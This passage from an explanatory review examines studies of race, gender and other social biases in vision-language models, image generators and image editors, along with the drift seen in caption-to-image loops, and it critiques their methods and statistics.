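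*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) tested five open VLMs on these images and GPT-4o on a sample of them. The open models produced 57 million responses. A program scored each response's toxicity from 0 to 1. The main measure was the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a set, calculated separately for each of three random seeds. When the models were asked for five keywords about the person, the average gap for sets varying race and gender was 0.20 for BakLLaVA, the worst model, and 0.05 for GPT-4o.

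This measure is hard to interpret because the highest and lowest of 12 partly random responses will differ even if the model ignores race and gender. Larger sets also tend to have larger gaps, and most of the sets with the largest gaps had 30 images each.

In the sets with the largest gaps, Black people received the most toxic response in 40–50% of cases, although they appeared in only 2 of the 12 images. Obese people received it in 60–80% of cases, although they appeared in 2 of 10. Some of this may come from the scoring program, which can be biased against text that mentions certain groups. But the VLMs also rated obese people lower for job performance, while most other numerical ratings showed no meaningful differences. GPT-4o refused to describe obese people 4–6% of the time, about five times its rate for the other groups.

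### Editing only the face

PAIRS and SocialCounterfactuals use pictures of people who don't exist. FOCUS, published in January 2026, starts from real photographs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, chose eight photographs for each of six occupations, including CEO, nurse and cook. They had Google's Nano Banana Pro edit each face into ten versions, covering five races and two genders. The prompt told it to keep the background, clothes, pose, expression and approximate age. (The editor is only a tool here. A later section covers tests of editors themselves.)

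The 480 images went to five VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three tasks:

1. The model saw two versions of a photograph and chose which person seemed to earn more, to be better educated or to be more comfortable to approach for directions. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent choices.
2. The model saw one version and chose a salary bracket or a level of education.
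3. The model saw one version with a short biography and recommended a salary. Every portrait for an occupation appeared with the same 50 biographies.

In the first task, the models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. In the income choices, Gemini chose the same group more than 90% of the time for 79% of the pairings between groups. White men were often chosen as the higher earners, and Black women usually were not.

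However, the prompt for this task told the models to imitate how people might judge by appearance, even if those judgments reflected stereotypes. A model that had learned the stereotypes would give these answers just by following the instruction. The choices therefore show that the models associate faces with income, but not that they would use this association without being told to.

The other two tasks had no such instruction, and their results were weaker. The table counts the results that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

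| Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two versions | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Choose a salary or education bracket | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Recommend a salary, all occupations together | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Each result in the first two rows is for one model and one question, and each result in the last row is for one model. Combining occupations can hide effects that point in opposite directions, so the researchers also tested each occupation separately. Llama's salary recommendations differed by race in all six occupations. GPT-5's differed only for doctors, and 1 significant result in 18 tests is about what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing the face can significantly alter recommended salaries, which is well supported for Llama but not for GPT-5.

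The amount of bias that appeared depended on the question, as it did with Marin-Llobet and colleagues' faceless workers, so a result from one kind of question isn't enough to judge a model's behaviour in general.

### Prompts that differ in one word

The same method works for generators, and text is easier to control than photographs. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) wrote three versions of each of roughly 73,000 prompts, such as "a person on the shore of lake", "a man on the shore of lake" and "a woman on the shore of lake". They ran every version through three early releases of Stable Diffusion. Each generator started from the same random noise for all three versions of a prompt, so only the word for the person could make the images differ.

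The researchers found that the neutral image was, on average, more similar to the masculine image than to the feminine one in every set of prompts and with every version of the generator. The difference was small. By one measure, with Stable Diffusion 2.0, about 39% of the image differed between the neutral and feminine versions and 36% between the neutral and masculine versions. The researchers then ran one triplet with 1,000 different random starts, and the neutral images were again closer to the masculine ones.

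They summarise this as "person = man". A simpler explanation is that the neutral prompts produced more men than women, which would raise the average similarity to the masculine images. The pattern may also not hold for newer generators. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which generated mostly images of women in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, would probably show the opposite.

The results for objects are more interesting, because they concern parts of the picture that the prompt didn't mention. For one set of prompts, 91% of the baseball teams that a detection program found in the gendered images came from masculine prompts. For families and salads, the figures were only 11% and 22%. Objects that the prompt did name appeared at similar rates for both genders in most of the tests. Wu and colleagues therefore advise users to name the objects they want. (The detection program is fallible. One of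 the items it linked most strongly to men was "cocktail dress".)

### Objects "for" women and men

A stereotype can also appear in a picture with nobody in it. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) used five image generators to make pictures of eight kinds of object, such as a car, a laptop and a toaster. For each object, one prompt named only the object and nine others added a group, as in "car for women" or "car for elderly". Each generator made 20 images per prompt, for 8,000 in all, and GPT-4o recorded features such as colour and body type.

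| Generator | Object | No group named | Group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | Toaster | 100% silver | Women: 90% light pink |
| GPT Image-1 | Car | 100% sedans | Young adults: 100% hatchbacks |
| GPT Image-1 | Teddy bear | 85% tan | Black people: 100% chocolate brown |
| FLUX.2 Pro | Clock | 75% analogue wall clocks | Men: 100% wristwatches |
| Imagen 4 | Laptop | 80% silver | Women: 80% rose gold |

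To test whether such shifts were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the images between the plain prompt and the group prompt 10,000 times and measured the difference each time. In 269 of 360 cases, the real difference was larger than 99% of the shuffled ones. Chance would produce about four such cases. On average, images from the plain prompts were closest to those for middle-aged people and white people, and furthest from those for elderly people and women.

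In 26.6% of the paper's combinations, all 20 images shared the same feature. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because the features include whether there is text in the background, and the table shows that GPT Image-1's toasters and cars were already uniform when the prompt named no group. The change from silver to pink is the evidence of a stereotype.

Some prompts also changed more than the group they named. "Car for White people" contains the name of a colour, and both GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image generated 20 white cars. Qwen-Image likewise generated only black backpacks for Black people. These generators may have linked the colour to the people or applied the colour word to the object, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

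A user who adds "for women" to a prompt presumably expects it to make some difference to the image. Choi and colleagues accept that real preferences may differ between groups. They object to images that exaggerate those differences, but they had no data on preferences to compare the images with. The problem is clearest when the result is absurd, as when Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro both drew menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women".

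Telling three of the generators to avoid stereotypical styles reduced the differences between groups by 31% on average. GPT Image-1 did this mostly by making the cars for women and men nearly identical, which removed the stereotype without adding variety.

### When the pair differs in something else

These experiments can show that an attribute caused a change in the output only if nothing else in the input changed, and image models rarely change one attribute alone. The image editor used for *GeoBiaset* visibly altered the backgrounds when it added people. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports that its editing model tended to remove make-up when it changed feminine features, so a model that responded to make-up would seem to respond to gender.

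Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that it is also a problem if small accidental differences increase a model's bias. That would be a fault, though perhaps a different one. Accidental differences that favour no group tend to cancel out over many pairs, but missing make-up does not, because it goes with gender every time. A larger sample would therefore only make the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

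Researchers can measure such side effects and test whether they matter. Niccoli and colleagues ran tests with masks and found that neither background changes nor the covered area fully explained the drop in accuracy. In FOCUS, the face changed about six times as much as the rest of the picture. About 12% of the edited faces had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph, but excluding those faces barely changed which groups the models described as comfortable to approach.

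A check with a second editor was less reassuring. The researchers remade a quarter of the FOCUS images with an OpenAI model and repeated the questions about salary and education brackets. They report that the overall patterns held, but in 5 of 12 comparisons, results from the two editors showed the same group ahead in only half the cases, which is no better than chance. The samples were small, with two photographs per occupation, so the mismatch may come from noise in the VLMs' answers rather than from the editor. Either way, the direction of a small gap in FOCUS is uncertain.

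Two studies also compared results from synthetic images with results from real ones. Howard and colleagues ran their prompts on 4,934 real photographs, and the most toxic responses again concerned Black people. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) measured how much more strongly words about crime directed a model to Black people's faces than words for occupations did. The score was 0.092 on SocialCounterfactuals and 0.047 on real faces. The synthetic images may have exaggerated the effect, but the margins of error overlap and both exclude zero. Neither set of real photographs consists of counterfactual pairs, so these checks support the direction of the results more than their size.

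Editing only the face can leave a woman's face on a body that looks like a man's, and this mismatch could affect the salary a model predicts. Chen and colleagues therefore split the bracket questions by whether the edited face matched the gender of the person in the original photograph. They measured the gap between men and women as a fraction of the women's average.

| | All images | Face matches body | Face doesn't match body |
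|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
| Education | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.121 |

The gap remained when face and body matched, so the mismatch can't account for all of it. But the matching men and women come from different photographs, so their clothes and surroundings differ too. In the last column, the men's faces are on the women's bodies, in the women's clothes. If bodies and clothes had produced the gap, it would have shrunk or reversed there, but it grew slightly. This is a good answer to the objection about mismatched bodies, though most of the gender gaps in this task were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

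### What a change of face leaves out

A deeper objection is that nobody can change a person's race and keep everything else the same. Race affects where people live, how others treat them and what opportunities they have, so it is hard to imagine a person of another race with an otherwise identical life. Howard and colleagues agree, but reply that they changed pictures rather than people, and that the skin tone in a picture can change while the background stays the same.

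This reply supports only the narrow claim that the model responds to certain visible features. It doesn't show how the model treats real photographs of Black people, which may differ from those of white people in clothes, hair and setting. Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that asking Midjourney for a "Black woman" produces features stereotypically associated with Black women, so the images cover only part of the range of real people. FOCUS keeps the original clothes, so it can't detect a bias that works through clothing. Such a bias is plausible, because when Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of a worker's clothes from blue to pink, the models' internal association with men weakened substantially.

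Even a difference that race certainly caused isn't always a fault. Doctor-or-nurse questions are easy to judge because the answer shouldn't depend on skin colour, but stories are harder. Fraser and Kiritchenko suggest that it may be reasonable for a story about a Black character to mention discrimination, and that ignoring race can mean ignoring racism. But they also doubt the value of inventing hardship for a fictional character, since it may only repeat a stereotype.

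## Portraits before and after AI editing

Image editing models are the easiest image models to check for bias, because the input and output are both pictures of the same person and the user specifies what should change. If someone asks to appear as a lawyer, the clothes and background may change, but the person's apparent race, gender and age should not. Researchers can use the original portrait as the baseline, so they don't have to choose between equal shares of each group and workforce statistics.

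Some instructions make it harder to separate requested changes from unrequested ones. A request to look thirty years older asks for wrinkles and grey hair, and a request to look like a fashion model might reasonably lead to studio lighting that makes skin look lighter. But on any ordinary reading, a request to look like a lawyer or a fashion model doesn't ask for a change of race.

The 2023 headshot with new blue eyes was a single case. Audits of editors repeat the same instructions with many portraits.

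### BiasPainter and other early tests

*InstructPix2Pix* (2022), which introduced an early model for following written editing instructions, warned that its edits reflected correlations between profession and gender. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *New Job, New Gender?*, built a test for such correlations, called BiasPainter. It works as follows:

1. Collect portraits. The researchers used 54, with three for each combination of three races, two genders and three age groups.
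2. Collect neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a lawyer". They used 228, covering professions, personality traits, activities and objects. Ten people rated how strongly each word related to race, gender or age, and the researchers dropped the words with high ratings.
3. Have the model edit every portrait with every prompt, which gives 12,312 pictures per model.
4. Score each change. For gender, the score is +1 if a man becomes a woman, −1 if a woman becomes a man and 0 otherwise. For age, it is the change in years divided by 25. For race, it is the change in the brightness of the facial skin, in grey levels, divided by 20.
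5. Average the scores for each word.

Wang and colleagues tested Midjourney, DALL-E 2, InstructPix2Pix and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The words "nurse" and "secretary" tended to turn men into women, while "CEO", "president", "rude" and "grumpy" tended to turn women into men. InstructPix2Pix, the only one of the six designed specifically for editing, had the lowest overall bias score.

The published gender scores don't quite fit the method. Half of the 54 portraits already show women, so an average over all of them could never exceed 0.5, yet several words score 1.0. All the listed gender scores are also multiples of one ninth, so the researchers seem to have used nine portraits of one gender for each word. If so, a score of 1.0 for "nurse" means that editing turned all nine portraits of men into portraits of women.

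Skin brightness is a poor measure of race because it also depends on lighting. InstructPix2Pix's "bartender" edits darkened faces by about 44 grey levels on average, more than the 30-level difference between the white and Black people in the original portraits. Moving everyone into a dimly lit bar might have the same effect. Wang and colleagues report that BiasPainter agreed with human annotators 90.8% of the time, but they left out the borderline cases, and for race they asked the annotators only about skin tone.

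Slightly earlier, Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to edit portraits to show people as doctors, CEOs, dishwashers and fast-food workers. They varied the edit strength, which controls how much noise the program adds to the photograph before redrawing it. At higher strengths, the edited image follows the prompt more closely and preserves less of the photograph. The table shows how often the person's apparent gender changed when the program edited real photographs to show doctors and CEOs.

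| Edit strength | White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.8 (default) | 48% | 42% | 20% | 4% |
| 1.0 (maximum) | 76% | 72% | 8% | 8% |

The paper's main figures, 78% for women and 6% for men, were measured at the maximum editing strength and include computer-generated portraits. At that setting the program works much like an ordinary image generator, so it draws mostly men regardless of who is in the photograph. At the lowest strength, the figures for women and men differed little. Each percentage is based on 50 pictures, so small gaps could be due to chance.

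Saravanan and colleagues also measured skin colour with the individual typology angle, a dermatology scale on which higher angles mean lighter skin. *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of skin tone in virtual humans, divides this scale into six classes. The average face of the Black women had an angle of −16, in the second-darkest class. After editing at the default strength, the angle was −7 for doctors and CEOs and −11 for dishwashers and fast-food workers, both still in that class. At the maximum strength, it was 8 for dishwashers and fast-food workers, still in the same class, and 22 for doctors and CEOs, in a lighter one.

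A general tendency to lighten photographs would affect both groups of jobs, so the difference between them suggests that the job mattered too. However, each figure describes a single average face and has no margin of error. White women's skin became slightly darker, from 39 to 35 for doctors and CEOs at the default strength, so the program may have been shifting everyone towards its own typical skin tone.

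### An audit of 5,040 edited portraits

BiasPainter's word scores combine people of all races, so they show which words change a portrait but not whose portraits change most. The 2026 audit by Seo and colleagues compares groups. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups, and wrote 20 instructions that don't mention race, skin tone or gender. Ten concern occupations, such as senior executive or cleaner, and ten concern what the researchers call vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair, ageing or receiving free food.

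Three editors with publicly available weights (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) each applied every instruction to every portrait once, which produced 5,040 pictures. Two VLMs, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, compared each picture with the original and scored it from 1 to 5 on several scales:

- **Edit success.** A score of 1 means that the editor ignored the instruction, and 5 means that it followed it completely. A score of 1 or 2 counts as soft erasure.
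- **Race change and gender change.** A score of 1 means no change, 3 an ambiguous change and 5 a complete change. A score of 3 or more on either scale counts as stereotype replacement.
- **Skin tone.** A score of 3 means no change, 4 slightly lighter and 5 much lighter. Scores below 3 mean darker.

Despite its name, stereotype replacement in these results includes any unrequested change of race or gender, whether or not it fits a stereotype.

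Soft erasure, in which the editor fails to make the requested change, affected 3% of Qwen's pictures, 6% of FLUX.2's and 22% of Step1X-Edit's. Seo and colleagues report these figures by editor but not by race, so we can't tell from them whether the editors fail more often for some groups.

Depending on the AI editor, 62–71% of the edited portraits showed lighter skin than the originals. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The editors lightened skin under both kinds of instruction, including instructions that suggested poverty or illness, so a general tendency to lighten skin seems more likely than a response to prestigious jobs.

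Among white people, 44% of the pictures also counted as lighter, so some of the lightening may come from brighter lighting or smoother skin in edited pictures generally. The gap of about 30 percentage points between white people and Indian or Black people is stronger evidence of bias, though it may exist partly because very light skin has less room to become lighter.

The proportional difference was much larger for race change. Averaged over the three editors, 14% of the edited Indian portraits scored 3 or more, compared with 1% of the white ones.

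| Race in the original portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

White people had the lowest rate with all three editors, often by a wide margin, but the group with the highest rate was different each time. There were only 12 portraits of each race, so a few unusual faces could change the order of the other groups. They are less likely to explain why white people had the lowest rate every time.

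In a smaller experiment on gender, Seo and colleagues gave two of the editors a man's and a woman's portrait together with sentences about occupations, and 84–86% of the results matched the stereotype for the job. However, most of the sentences contain "he" or "she", as in "The carpenter met with the teacher so that he could fix the cabinets." These pronouns always match the stereotype, so an editor could score high just by following the text.

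### What human raters saw

To check the VLMs, 30 people rated a sample of 500 edited pictures, with three people rating each picture. The table gives the average scores for the same pictures.

| | FLUX.2-dev | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone, VLMs | 3.64 | 3.46 | 3.59 |
| Skin tone, people | 3.22 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| Race change, VLMs | 1.62 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| Race change, people | 1.52 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
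| Edit success, VLMs | 4.63 | 3.90 | 4.60 |
| Edit success, people | 3.86 | 2.97 | 4.12 |

People and VLMs broadly agreed about race change but disagreed about skin tone. On the skin-tone scale, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. For FLUX.2, the VLMs' average was 3.64 and the human average was 3.22. For all three editors, people saw roughly a third as much lightening as the VLMs did.

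The paper doesn't report what share of the pictures people rated as lighter, but their average ratings cast doubt on the headline figure of 62–71%. If 62% of the human ratings had been "slightly lighter" and the rest "slightly darker", the average would have been 3.24, which is higher than the actual average for any of the editors. People could have rated that many pictures as lighter only if they also rated many as much darker. If they gave only the ratings "no change" and "slightly lighter", the averages imply that about 20% of the ratings were "slightly lighter". The share was higher if they rated some pictures as darker.

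Some of the difference probably comes from how the researchers combined the two VLMs' scores. When the scores were one point apart, the researchers averaged them and rounded up, so a picture counted as lighter if its scores were "no change" and "slightly lighter", but as unchanged if they were "no change" and "slightly darker". The prompt also included the race of the person in the original portrait, which may have influenced the scores.

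The human skin tone scores also varied by race, and white people's scores differed from everyone else's by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.02), although that test treats the pictures as independent and many of them show the same few people. The audit gives fairly good evidence that these editors lighten some groups more than others, but the 62–71% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often a person would notice the lightening.

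People also gave lower scores for edit success, so soft erasure may be more common than the VLMs' scores suggest.

### Describing the person in the instruction

Seo and colleagues tried to reduce these changes by adding a description of the person to the instruction. A VLM described the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and any distinctive features in the original portrait. For one portrait, the description began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". It didn't name the person's race, because the researchers wanted to avoid triggering stereotypes that the editor had learned.

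The remedy lowered the average race-change score for FLUX.2, the editor that had changed race most, by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.56 for East Asian people, but by only 0.06 for white people. FLUX.2 had changed the apparent race in only 1.3% of white people's pictures, so there was almost nothing to reduce, and the small drop doesn't mean that the remedy works less well for them.

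The reported reductions can't all be right if they use the same scale as the other results. They average 0.87 points across the seven races. But FLUX.2's average score was 1.62 before the change, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. The reductions in gender change have the same problem. The human ratings also improved with the descriptions, so the remedy probably helps, but it's unclear how much.

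The remedy also lowered edit success by 0.43 points on average. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from editors making less of the requested change, since an editor that returned every portrait unchanged would preserve race perfectly. The remedy also puts the extra work on the people whose appearance the editor is most likely to change.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy by telling the models to keep the same gender, race and age as in the input. The average bias score fell from 0.98 to 0.40 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.90 to 0.79 for version 2.1. They tested only the professions with the most extreme scores, and extreme scores tend to fall when researchers repeat a test, even if nothing else changes.

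### Changing hair, hats and head position

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, August 2026) tested more ordinary edits on a much larger scale. Nair, Pandit and Kerner gave six editing models instructions such as "Add a french beret hat" or "Add bright red hair". They applied four edits in a row to each of about 1,070 photographs from two collections of celebrity portraits, which produced about a million pictures.

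The researchers measured how well the editors carried out the instructions and found little difference between groups. In the larger celebrity collection, average scores for men and women differed by at most 2.6 points out of 100 for every editor except FLUX.1-dev, which performed poorly overall. The other collection had some exceptions. For example, Google's Nano Banana scored 75 when adding hats and glasses to dark-skinned women, compared with 82 overall.

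The groups differed much more in unrequested changes. A VLM recorded eight features before and after each edit: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, beard, moustache, hat, glasses and head position. If an editor was told only to make the hair red but also added stubble, that counted as one unrequested change. In the first collection, men had more of these changes than women in 19 of the 20 combinations of editor and type of edit.

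The second collection also has labels for light and dark skin. Dark-skinned men had the most unrequested changes in 23 of 24 combinations. The exception was again Nano Banana with hats and glasses, where dark-skinned women had the most. The table shows the results for instructions about hair, including beards and moustaches.

| Editor | Changes per 100 edits, all photographs | Dark-skinned men | Group with the next-highest rate |
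|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 17.0 | 32.1 | 15.3 (dark-skinned women) |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 18.8 | 33.3 | 17.0 (light-skinned men) |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | 23.5 | 38.5 | 20.9 (dark-skinned women) |
| BAGEL | 24.1 | 38.7 | 23.2 (light-skinned women) |
| Qwen-Edit | 32.1 | 49.9 | 28.5 (light-skinned women) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 72.2 | 106.7 | 76.9 (light-skinned men) |

The pattern is very consistent, but the choice of features may have exaggerated it. Two of the eight features are beards and moustaches, so an AI editor can mistakenly change more features on a bearded man than on a typical woman. This could explain part of the difference between men and women, but not why dark-skinned men had so many more changes than light-skinned men.

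The VLM's errors could also have contributed. It agreed with human annotators on about 80% of the features, but that overall figure doesn't show whether it made more errors for some groups. It was especially unreliable for hair that was neither clearly straight nor curly, such as a buzz cut. In 96 such cases, the annotators recorded no hair type, and the VLM agreed in only two. If it labeled the same short hair curly in one picture and straight in the next, it would record a change that hadn't happened. The collection also includes only 16 dark-skinned men, so a few men with cropped hair or beards could strongly affect the group's result.

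### How far the two studies conflict

Seo and colleagues found large differences between racial groups in the changes that editors made without being asked. Nair and colleagues also found large differences in these unrequested changes, but little difference in how well the editors performed, which is a separate measure.

The studies don't directly confirm each other either. The list of eight features doesn't include skin tone or race, so an editor could turn a Black man's skin white without adding to his count. Changing a moustache would affect Nair and colleagues' results but probably not Seo and colleagues' scores for race or skin tone.

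The studies come closest to conflicting on facial similarity. Nair and colleagues used a face recognition program to measure how much each person still looked like themselves after editing. If editors generally changed the faces of dark-skinned people more, those people's similarity scores should have fallen further. With FLUX.1-dev, scores consistently fell most for dark-skinned people, but most of the other editors showed only small differences by skin tone. This is weak evidence against the lightening that Seo and colleagues reported, because face recognition may not detect a modest change in skin colour.

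The instructions may explain more of the difference. Adding a beret doesn't require redrawing the face, while a request for a senior executive can lead the editing model to draw what it associates with executives. The photographs also differ, and models may preserve celebrities' faces better than strangers' because they learned those faces from their training data.

The two studies also used mostly different editors. Both tested a version of Qwen's editor, but Seo and colleagues added FLUX.2, while Nair and colleagues added two models from the FLUX.1 series. To find out whether the type of instruction accounts for the different results, a study could give the same editors the same portraits with both sets of instructions and measure skin colour directly.

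## Loops in which each output becomes the next input

Most comparisons so far stop after one step, from a photograph to a caption or from a prompt to a picture. In a loop, a captioner describes a photograph, a generator draws a new picture from the caption, the captioner describes that picture, and so on. Researchers can then compare the first input with the last output. A tendency too small to notice after one step may be obvious after fifty.

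### How small tendencies add up

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can change the share of women in a set of images. Suppose that 20% of the people in a set of photographs are women. In each round, 60% of the captions reveal the person's gender, and the generator draws that gender. The other 40% don't specify a gender, and the generator draws a woman for 90% of them. After one round, the share of women is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 90% = 48%. The table repeats the calculation for later rounds and for a second set that starts with 80% women.

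| Round | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | 84% |
| 2 | 65% | 86% |
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |

In this simple model, the skew has a limit: both sets end at 90%, the generator's default when a caption doesn't reveal gender. The loop gradually replaces what was in the photographs with that default, and does so faster when fewer captions reveal gender. If none did, the share would reach 90% after one round and stay there.

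### Lighthouses, cathedrals and palaces

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested whether long loops lose the content of their starting point. They had a language model write 100 one-sentence scenes, then repeatedly replaced the least distinctive scene with a more unusual one. In each round, SDXL drew the scene and LLaVA described the image "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words. They ran every scene for 100 rounds at each of seven temperature settings, which control how random LLaVA's wording is, for a total of 700 runs.

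One run began with a description of a prime minister poring over strategy documents. The first picture showed what might be a politician with a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, which became grander until it was a luxurious red room.

The captions quickly moved away from the original scenes. After about 20 rounds, the size of the change from one caption to the next had levelled off. Higher temperatures produced larger changes but led to the same kinds of picture, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". A clustering program sorted the 700 final captions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night.

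The count of 12 groups is uncertain. When the researchers analysed each temperature separately, the same method found roughly 15 to 20 groups among only 100 captions. If the groups were clear-cut, pooling the temperatures couldn't reduce their number. The researchers take the lower number as a sign that the temperatures share endpoints, which is plausible, but the count evidently depends on the method too. The final pictures are better evidence, because the same lone trees and rooms with three tall windows recur in runs that started from unrelated scenes.

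The team also tried every combination of four generators and four captioners, with 40 runs for each. All of them ended in clusters of similar pictures, with slight differences between combinations. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%, leaving about 85% unexplained by either. These figures don't measure which motifs appeared.

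Some runs continued for 1,000 rounds. The picture from round 100 usually seemed to persist, but runs sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later, according to Scimex's news release about the study, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. The researchers didn't analyse these long runs systematically, so nobody knows how common the switches are or whether some motifs outlast others.

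Hintze attributes the motifs to the training images, whose common denominator "is what we take pictures of". The paper compares the loops with experiments in which people pass on a story from memory, one after another, and it drifts towards what they already expected. The comparison fits the calculation above, but the team didn't examine the training images. They acknowledge that the 50-word limit may have strengthened the effect. The request for vivid, artistic descriptions may also have favoured stormy skies.

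Hintze and colleagues didn't record the gender, race or age of the people depicted. Judging by the labels, most of the 12 groups are places, so people may disappear from the images in a long loop before anyone can measure how the loop changes their depiction.

### Loops with longer captions

An earlier experiment found drift without convergence. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Conde, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started from 60 COCO photographs. For 40 generations, GPT-4o described each image in up to 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, and DALL-E 3 drew the next image from that caption. In one run, a child with a red frisbee on a beach had disappeared by generation 5. By generation 19, robed figures stood beneath a giant mandala surrounded by planets.

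At the end, only 40% of the runs still showed the kind of subject the original photograph was chosen to show. People, trains and apples appeared in about 80% of the generations in their runs, but fire hydrants appeared in only 28%. Nearly all the runs had a stretch of similar pictures, typically lasting about six generations, before the pictures changed. Pictures from different runs didn't become more alike.

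The two studies used different models, caption lengths and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. Conde and colleagues used a strict image measure, which gave two almost identical bathrooms a similarity of 0.51 out of 1 and two unrelated pictures 0.20. Two runs could easily both arrive at lighthouses and still get a low score. But comparing the words in the captions showed no growing resemblance between runs either. Longer captions may give runs more room to diverge.

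Much shorter loops also lose things. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, ran GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 for five rounds, starting with descriptions of one or two ordinary things on a white background. A single thing disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases, and two identical things did so in 24.4%. The researchers then tried 400 pairs of different things, three times each. In 246 of the pairs, at least one of the things went missing at some point. (A language model checked the captions, not the pictures, so some of the missing things may still have been visible.)

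Some odd combinations lasted. A cow beside a doughnut could turn into a pig, while a cow beside a can of cola remained. Similarity in meaning or appearance barely predicted which pairs would last, but systems from three companies tended to lose the same pairs, with correlations of about 0.5. The researchers think a pair lasts when its members often appear together in the training data, though they couldn't inspect that data.

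They did not measure gender or race. If their explanation is right, though, a loop should also lose people in unexpected roles. For example, the "woman mover" whom Qwen-Image often failed to draw would probably disappear within five rounds.

### Which people the loop replaces

Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, examined the people in the images. The original photographs came from PHASE, which contains everyday scenes labelled by activity and emotion, and RAF-DB, which contains close-up faces labelled by emotion. LLaVA described what the person in each photograph was doing or feeling, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated a new image from the description.

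| Photographs | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Women | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Younger people | 33.1% | 85.8% |
| Sports (PHASE) | Women | 9.3% | 19.9% |
| Happy people (PHASE) | Women | 50.4% | 77.2% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Women | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Asian people | 16.4% | 0.65% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Black people | 8.2% | 19.7% |
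| Angry faces (RAF-DB) | Women | 33.9% | 84.4% |

For both collections, the paper's text gives the share of women among happy people as 59.14% before and 91.96% after. These figures can't be right for PHASE, because the paper's counts there are 3,465 women among 6,880 people before and 5,332 among 6,905 after, which match the percentages in the table. The figures probably belong to RAF-DB alone, where the counts give similar shares of 61% and 94%.

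In the sports images, the share of women doubled, which goes against the stereotype of sport as male, but women were still only a fifth of the people shown.

The captions suggest why the changes occurred. The researchers had told LLaVA to describe only the activity or emotion in the picture. Most captions called the subject "person" or "they", and few mentioned age or ethnicity, so the generator had to supply these attributes. Neutral wording is usually considered a strength in a captioner, but in a loop it means that the generator's defaults determine whatever the caption leaves out.

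Cohen's kappa, which measures how often the label for a photograph matches the label for the picture made from it, supports this explanation. A kappa of 1 means the labels always match, and 0 means they match no more often than chance. For ethnicity in RAF-DB, kappa was between −0.02 and 0.04 for every emotion, so the ethnicity of the person in the photograph hardly affected the ethnicity of the person in the new picture. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all the outputs belong to one group, as they did here. Agreement was higher for gender in PHASE, where kappa was 0.26 for sports and 0.43 for posing. Captions of whole scenes may have included clothes or other details that hinted at gender.

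In an extra experiment, the loop started from prompts such as "a person feeling happy" instead of photographs. The people in the generated images were again mostly women, young and light-skinned. This is what the explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak because there were only five rounds for each of seven emotions.

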